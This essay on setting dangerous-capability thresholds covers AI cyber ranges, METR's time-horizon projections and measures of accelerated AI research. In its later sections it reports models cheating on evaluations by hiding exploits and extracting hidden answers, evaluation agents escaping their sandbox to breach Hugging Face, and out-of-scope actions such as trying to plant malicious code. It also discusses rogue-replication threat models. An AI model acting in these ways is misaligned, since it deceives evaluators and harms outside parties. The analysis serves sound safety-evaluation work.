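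Step counts are useful for forecasting because they rose for well over a year while completions stayed at zero. But predicting the first completion from the average gives a date that is too late, because the best runs reach the end long before the typical run does. The average rose from 11 steps with Opus 4.5 to 16 with Opus 4.6. Extending that line in February 2026 would have put the average at all 32 steps sometime in the autumn. The first completion came in April, when the average was 22.

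### The first completion as a trigger

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a series of thresholds for cyber capability. The lowest would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is above zero. Evaluators would fix the number of runs and the agent software in advance and allow 100 million tokens per run.

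They argue that the first completions marked a real change, since no model from before 2026 had managed one. They also think a threshold between no completions and some is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, because someone would have to defend the choice of figure. OpenAI and AISI had also independently treated the models that achieved the first completions as a significant step up in capability.

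Any completion of the range triggers the rule, so the confidence bound can't serve its purpose of stopping a single lucky run from deciding the result. A model with a true completion rate of zero would never complete the range, so even one completion rules out a rate of exactly zero and puts the lower bound above it. The lower bound is 0.25% after one success in ten runs and 0.0025% after one in 1,000.

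More runs also make the trigger more likely, when a safeguard against luck should do the opposite. A model with a true completion rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could register very few runs. With only three, a model that completes the range 20% of the time would avoid triggering the rule about half the time.

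After ten failures, the true rate could still be as high as 31% at the same confidence level. Anterola and colleagues list the completion rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5%, but the data don't establish this. Only five Opus 4.5 runs went to 100 million tokens, and five failures allow a rate as high as 52%.

To conclude with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below 5%, evaluators would need 59 runs without a completion. This wouldn't be expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000, not counting staff time and the computers that host the range.

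To exclude luck, the lower bound has to exceed some rate above zero. If that rate were 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would then pass or fail depending on which of its two published counts evaluators used. A model with a true completion rate of 20% would fall short about two thirds of the time, so ten runs are too few for this rule.

A better argument for acting on one completion is that attackers can try again. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would cost an attacker about $8,500 per success on a network like The Last Ones. A real defender might notice the first few failures, but many small companies have nobody monitoring their networks. A very low trigger is therefore a reasonable precaution, as long as evaluators first read the record of the run to check that the completion was genuine. They need to check because AISI reported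 in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The trigger was proposed three months after the leading developers' models had passed it, but it can still be a target for developers that trail them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far on the range as Opus 4.5 had, which put it almost seven months behind. If that lag held, the first open-weight model would complete The Last Ones around November 2026. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

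### The token budget

A completion rate also depends on how long evaluators let the model work. AISI found that models kept making progress up to the largest token budget it tried. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. They describe this as a rise in the completion rate, but AISI made the measurement before any model had completed the range, so the gain must have been in the number of steps completed.

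If a model's average rises 59% to 16 steps when its budget increases from 10 million to 100 million tokens, it would average about ten steps at the smaller budget. That six-step difference is as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An evaluator who used the smaller budget to save money could therefore underestimate a new model by roughly one generation. A cut score of "16 steps" or "one completion" has a fixed meaning only if the token budget is specified.

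The token budget affects the measured trend as well as the current score. AISI says recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so a low cap makes progress look slower than it is. Its own measure of progress on shorter cyber tasks uses a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

Anterola and colleagues give each model a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, which makes models comparable, as a shared threshold requires. But attackers can spend more. At the prices AISI gives, 100 million tokens from Opus 4.6 costs $85, and a gang that hopes for a ransom of $1 million could easily spend ten times that on one victim. A developer therefore can't claim that the gang would fail just because the model failed at 100 million tokens. The same $85 buys about seven billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro,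 a weaker open-weight model. An inability claim would be clearer if it stated the largest budget tested and which attackers could afford more.

### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a more realistic range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent must take administrative control of the research systems. The designers added much stronger security and did not deliberately include a route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

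AISI published the first results on December 1, 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones months earlier, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

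The exact cut score on Zero Energy hardly matters so far because the jump in completion rate was so sharp. Eleven successes in 11 runs put the true rate above about 71%, so any cut between 1% and 70% would flag both Astra models and pass GPT-5.6 Sol. But the completion rate went from zero to 100% between a model from July and one from September, so a forecaster following the range would have seen no trend that predicted the jump.

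The agents also had an easier start than AISI intended. A faulty router setting let them reach internal systems from the beginning, although they had no passwords. AISI had switched off one built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The range's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was there to respond to alerts. All the models ran without their usual safeguards.

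These conditions probably make the target easier than a well-run company, but perhaps not easier than an average one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but said the test doesn't show that they could go unnoticed by a capable security team. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because better agent software or a human helper might improve them.

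The models may have improved least at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on tests done with OpenAI, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
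| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion barely changed while success on long scenarios more than doubled. A range without defenders would capture nearly all of this progress but would not test evasion. If real attacks usually fail because someone notices them, the link curve could be almost flat between these two models, despite the rise from zero to 100% on Zero Energy. Evasion matters much less if most victims have nobody watching for attacks. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges on real systems, and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

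### Incidents as bounds

Real intrusions can help to place a cut score without any assumption about how realistic a range is. Suppose that a model was decisive in an attack, meaning the attack would have failed or never happened without it, and that the harm reached the hazard threshold. If danger rises with the score, the true cut score can't be above that model's score:

*s\** ≤ *s*(model)

Investigators have to establish that the harm was large enough and that the model was decisive in causing it, and evaluators need a score for the same version of the model under similar conditions. One incident isn't enough to locate a threshold stated as a rate, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in attackers' chance of success, because a single success doesn't show how many attempts failed.

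The bound also applies only to similar attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a threshold as a gate that a particular actor has to reach. A state's hackers start much closer to it than a novice does, so the same model may be decisive for one and useless to the other.

**Espionage with Claude.** In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. No model available at the time had completed The Last Ones. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the campaign, averaged 11 steps, so the model involved probably scored no higher.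 If this campaign reached the hazard threshold, the cut score is at most about 11 steps, and a trigger set at full completion comes too late.

The campaign probably does not support this bound. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly or with more staff. The known harm was also far below the levels in developers' frameworks. The case does show that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion even if it fails to finish a simulated one, because people can step in where the model would get stuck. AISI's ranges test the agent alone, so they don't measure this kind of help.

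**The Hugging Face breach.** In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS, which cites OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The intrusion would not have happened without the models.

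CSIS gives no test scores for these models, so we can't yet tell what proxy test score corresponds to the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest public model that month, led on The Last Ones but later failed every run on Zero Energy. If the agents behind the breach were about as capable as Sol, then agents that score zero on Zero Energy can still break into a real technology company. But OpenAI may have been testing a stronger model, and many agents working together are not comparable to a single agent on a test range.

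The breach bounds a capability threshold much better than a hazard threshold. It is strong evidence that these agents could get into a working company's systems without human direction. But the reported result was stolen test answers, not mass casualties or billions in losses. A criminal also might not have had the same models, computing power or freedom from safeguards.

AISI also found agents acting against real people and organisations during its range tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The models had internet access and no filters against misuse. Both models named in the report, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were at the top of the results for The Last Ones,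 but the attempt caused no known damage, so their scores don't set an upper bound on the cut score for severe harm.

**Attacks on governments.** The Straits Times reports that separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department in late 2026. Engadget identifies the department as Work and Pensions and says some of its online services were down for days. These cases may be the most useful for placing a cut score because outside attackers caused real disruption. However, neither report names a model or explains how much it contributed, and "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better phishing email to an agent that ran the whole attack.

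### Criminals with a model and agents on their own

The attacks on governments and the breach at Hugging Face are evidence about two different links between score and harm. When a criminal uses a model, the risk depends on uplift, which in turn depends on what the person could already do and whether safeguards stop the model from helping. An agent acting on its own has no attacker to compare it with, so the risk depends on its capability, how well its operators contain it and how readily it takes actions that nobody asked for. A developer could train the agent to take fewer such actions without changing its score on any cyber range.

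The two risks become more closely connected as agents need less help. In RAND's earlier study, people with chatbots showed no statistically significant uplift, perhaps because they had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves. Claude Code did the work itself, so the user's lack of skill hardly mattered. When an agent can complete an attack alone, a novice's chance of success is close to the agent's own, so a range score measures uplift fairly directly. When an attack still needs human decisions, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, the range score can underestimate uplift.

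### When no incident has happened

If a model has been available for some time and nobody is known to have used it to cause serious harm, this is some evidence that its score is below the hazard threshold. The evidence is usually weak, because safeguards, restricted access or poor detection could also explain the absence of known harm.

A year without known incidents is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model would lead to ten serious incidents a year if everyone could use it freely. Safeguards and access rules prevent 90% of these, and investigators notice and correctly attribute 30% of the rest. The expected number of known incidents is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 a year, and there is a 74% chance of seeing none. An evaluator who had thought the model 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that only to 43% after such a year.

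With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can restrict access. In the same example, the expected number of known incidents rises to three, and a year with no known incidents would lower the evaluator's probability from 50% to about 5%. Evaluators could therefore learn more from the record of open-weight models than from that of a model like Mythos Preview, which few people could use. However, they would learn it late, because only old models have a long enough record, and their developers can no longer withdraw them.

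## Time-horizon projections compared with agents' real work

Incidents show what a model can do only after the fact. METR has tried to anticipate danger by projecting time horizons forward and judging whether even a very high projection would be dangerous. Its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the fullest public example, and enough later models now exist to check parts of it.

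### The six-month projection

METR considered two hazards, which it sees as steps towards AI systems taking control from people. In the first, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off a rapid series of improvements. The second is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run without humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. Either could begin inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months.

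1. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for this one.
3. It extended each sample's growth forward as though OpenAI had had the model 60 days earlier, since companies may use models internally before releasing them.
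4. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.
5. It estimated that most other ways of extrapolating would give an upper limit below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours was too low for either hazard.

With the 60 days included, the projection covers roughly seven months of growth. A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 9 hours if it doubled every four months. The figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is higher because it allows for both fast growth and the possibility that the starting measurement was too low.

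The 20-hour limit applies only if no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power breaks the trend. METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it couldn't verify, including confidential information supporting the limit.

To check how long a horizon its test could measure, METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task into one imaginary agent. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours when METR excluded the tasks it suspected were faulty. So METR hadn't shown that its test could detect a 20-hour horizon.

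### Why METR considered 20 hours safe

The first four steps forecast a score, and only the fifth relates it to danger, by treating 20 hours as a rule-out score. METR didn't estimate the cut score, which is the horizon at which either hazard would begin.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or five hours. That ratio is too high for some later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is only about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

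A tenfold speed-up also leaves very little time for human work. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If it takes 15%, the speed-up can't exceed 6.7 times, even if the AI writes the code instantly. Rogue agents would have to run complex operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop them, which METR expected to require much more reliability than agents would have.

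METR argued that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding tasks made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. METR's test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. METR's *Notes* give an example from March 2026, in which recent agents wrote code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. If that share were the same for tasks of every length, an agent could never produce acceptable code more than about half the time, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon for such code. Human feedback could probably make some of the rejected code acceptable.

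These are good reasons to think that 20 hours is below the cut score, but they don't show how far below. Kokotajlo's forecast for a related milestone, AI that could replace a company's programmers, required a horizon of one year at 80% reliability. A year of work is roughly 2,000 hours, or 100 times METR's limit. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, models' horizons would take between 1.6 and 2.4 years to grow from 20 hours to 2,000. A developer could reasonably accept METR's conclusion for the next six months and still have almost no idea when its own inability claim would stop being true.

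### The developer trial

METR's main experimental evidence about real work is a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers proposed tasks from their own work, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers felt that AI had made them faster.

The leading models had time horizons of about an hour at the time, so the trial gives one point on the link curve between time horizon and research speed, with a one-hour horizon corresponding to 0.84 times normal speed. This supports METR's view that benchmark scores can rise well before productivity does. But a 20-hour horizon is more than four doublings away, and a single point can't show how quickly research speed rises between the two. AI research also differs from maintaining open-source software because much of it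 consists of running new experiments.

When METR repeated the study in late 2025, AI's usefulness created a problem because some developers avoided proposing tasks they didn't want to do without it. One told METR (2026) that he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Such choices can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has twenty tasks that each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts ten of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others. The whole set takes 400 hours without AI and 220 with it, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the developer proposes only the ten tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no benefit.

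This makes trials less reliable as models approach the hazard threshold, much as saturation does for benchmarks. Researchers could assign all of a developer's tasks for a month instead of letting the developer choose, but few professionals may agree to work for a month without AI. METR has also tried to use records of work with AI to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. METR researcher Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts from staff there who used Claude Code.

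### The models that followed

The table gives METR's measurements of some of the models released during the projection period, as copied by Metavert.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
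| Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

The limit held for these OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the projection's end date, and even the top of its range is below the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. However, the limit was also meant to cover internal models, and OpenAI may have had a stronger one. The comparison is also inexact because METR (2026) had enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 in January.

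METR projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and Mythos Preview exceeded it in the month the projection was for. The projection used the growth rate of OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't count against it. The result does show that a limit for one company can't serve as a limit for the industry. Anyone worried about the two hazards would care about the most capable model from any company.

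The 17.4-hour figure is doubtful because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is a safer description. Even after the January expansion, only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more. A few results on those tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon, which helps explain why the top of Mythos Preview's range is 55 hours. METR's test was therefore losing precision just below the 20-hour limit, and the unknown cut score lay somewhere beyond that.

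### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

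| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting an attempt in which Sol cheated as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have completed the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Excluding the attempt assumes that Sol would have done about as well on that task as on others of similar length, which seems unlikely if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it found hard. Excluding these attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

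The highest estimate is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 13 to 20 months of progress, depending on which of METR's two doubling times is used. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, or half a doubling. Within seven months, a minor scoring choice had become a larger source of error than the uncertainty about growth.

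The right way to score cheating may also depend on the hazard. A model that cheats on a research task hasn't done the research, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense when the concern is faster AI progress. When the concern is rogue replication, counting it as a failure could hide a relevant skill, because a model that escapes human control would benefit from finding and exploiting flaws in its environment, as Sol did when it cheated.

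METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is probably right, but the argument is weaker than the one from November, because the trend only shows what to expect from a new model and can't rule out that the model has departed from it.

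### Agents at work inside AI companies

In its November assessment, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real ability. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that this holds for some work but not all. METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used their best internal models in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one test, MirrorCode, agents working without the source code recreated complex programs that would take people weeks. During this period, the best public model had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

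This matters for the first hazard because parts of AI research are also easy to verify. An agent that makes a training program run faster can check the result by timing it. If agents can do weeks of such work, a 20-hour limit on the general horizon could give false reassurance about how much they speed up research. The size of the speedup would depend largely on whether the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, holds everything else up.

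The November assumption fits the second hazard better. METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, all of which a rogue agent would need. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

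The same time horizon can therefore overstate one dangerous ability and understate another. A developer would need a separate cut score for each hazard, and probably a separate set of tasks.

### Measuring acceleration directly

AI companies can observe their own research, so they could measure how much AI speeds it up instead of inferring this from a time horizon. Anthropic's policy takes this approach. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2, from April 2026, sets a threshold at the point where Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant AI contributions. The doubling must also plausibly come largely from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff or computing power.

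Anthropic defines twice the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a ninefold total, a year at twice the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Most of the available figures are about productivity. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that early-2026 AI tools multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt a change this large. An obvious one is the developer trial, whose participants thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard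 economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The eightfold rise doesn't mean an eightfold speed-up, partly because people write more code when it takes less effort.

None of these figures shows researchers working ten times as fast, but this only weakly supports METR's November judgment because Kwa's estimate is a lower bound. If he is right, the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic has already more than doubled, and nobody outside the company can tell how much faster its research as a whole is moving.

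### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions made the results nearly uninformative. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

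More broadly, METR objected to Anthropic's focus on full automation. AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work, and the speed-up might itself be dangerous. Everyone surveyed could say that a model can't replace a researcher even if it had doubled the speed of research.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because, in the three months since the model's release, METR's own tests had found no such ability and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any major field. A company can't use that kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't exist until after the release.

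Outsiders also have trouble checking such claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case relies substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this material, but the public has to trust both organisations.

METR has since set out its own approach in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which includes guidance on analysing how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside a company. METR still evaluates individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but it considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing each model at release. This seems right for research acceleration, because a company benefits from a model as soon as its own staff can use it.

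### A threshold on the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that outsiders could check. A model would cross it by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's newest leading model scores C₂ and an earlier one scored C₁, the rate of progress is

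r = (C₂ − C₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are the release dates, at least three months apart. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its baseline rate, r₀. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because otherwise steady acceleration would raise the baseline too.

The test on Mythos Preview used Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed to score about 175 to cross the threshold.

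The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anterola and colleagues argue that it matches Anthropic's factor of two, because three months at five times the normal rate and a year at twice the rate each produce one extra year of progress. But their test doesn't add up extra progress over time. A company could run at four times the normal rate for two years, gaining six extra years of progress, without reaching the factor of five. A year at Mythos Preview's factor of 2.66 would meet Anthropic's threshold if AI had caused the acceleration.

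It is hard to establish why progress sped up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models have risen roughly two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Mythos Preview's rate is within that range, so a change in how companies build models might explain much of it, even if no research was automated. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress could justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because defences would have less time to adapt.

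A company could also affect the result by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had scored 175 but Anthropic had held it back for another 60 days, the measured rate would have fallen from five times the baseline to about 3.4 times the baseline. Auditors would need to know when the model first became available inside the company, so they would again rely on private information. METR has looked for signs that companies can't control in this way. In August 2026, its researchers examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had made such discoveries more frequent.

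A rate-based threshold also gives a late warning. After three months at five times the normal rate, a company has made 15 months of normal progress. Anterola and colleagues add that the newest model's score reflects help from earlier models, so progress may be faster still once researchers start using the new one. They call the threshold conservative for this reason, meaning that it requires little of companies, but it is incautious as a way to prevent harm.

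Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* therefore recommends a much lower trigger. Its author thinks a threefold acceleration could be extremely dangerous and would probably require AI that can do more than 75% of AI research tasks. Because progress might soon speed up further, the author recommends that companies pause by default when they detect a twofold acceleration. This leaves more time to respond, but a twofold acceleration is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation or from the effect of a change like the arrival of reasoning models.

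Even a perfect measurement of acceleration wouldn't show how much harm would follow. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with forecasters, defined a threefold acceleration and included questions about its consequences, such as the risk of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. A developer would need answers to such questions to justify a limit of two, three or five times the normal rate, and for now those answers can come only from expert judgment.
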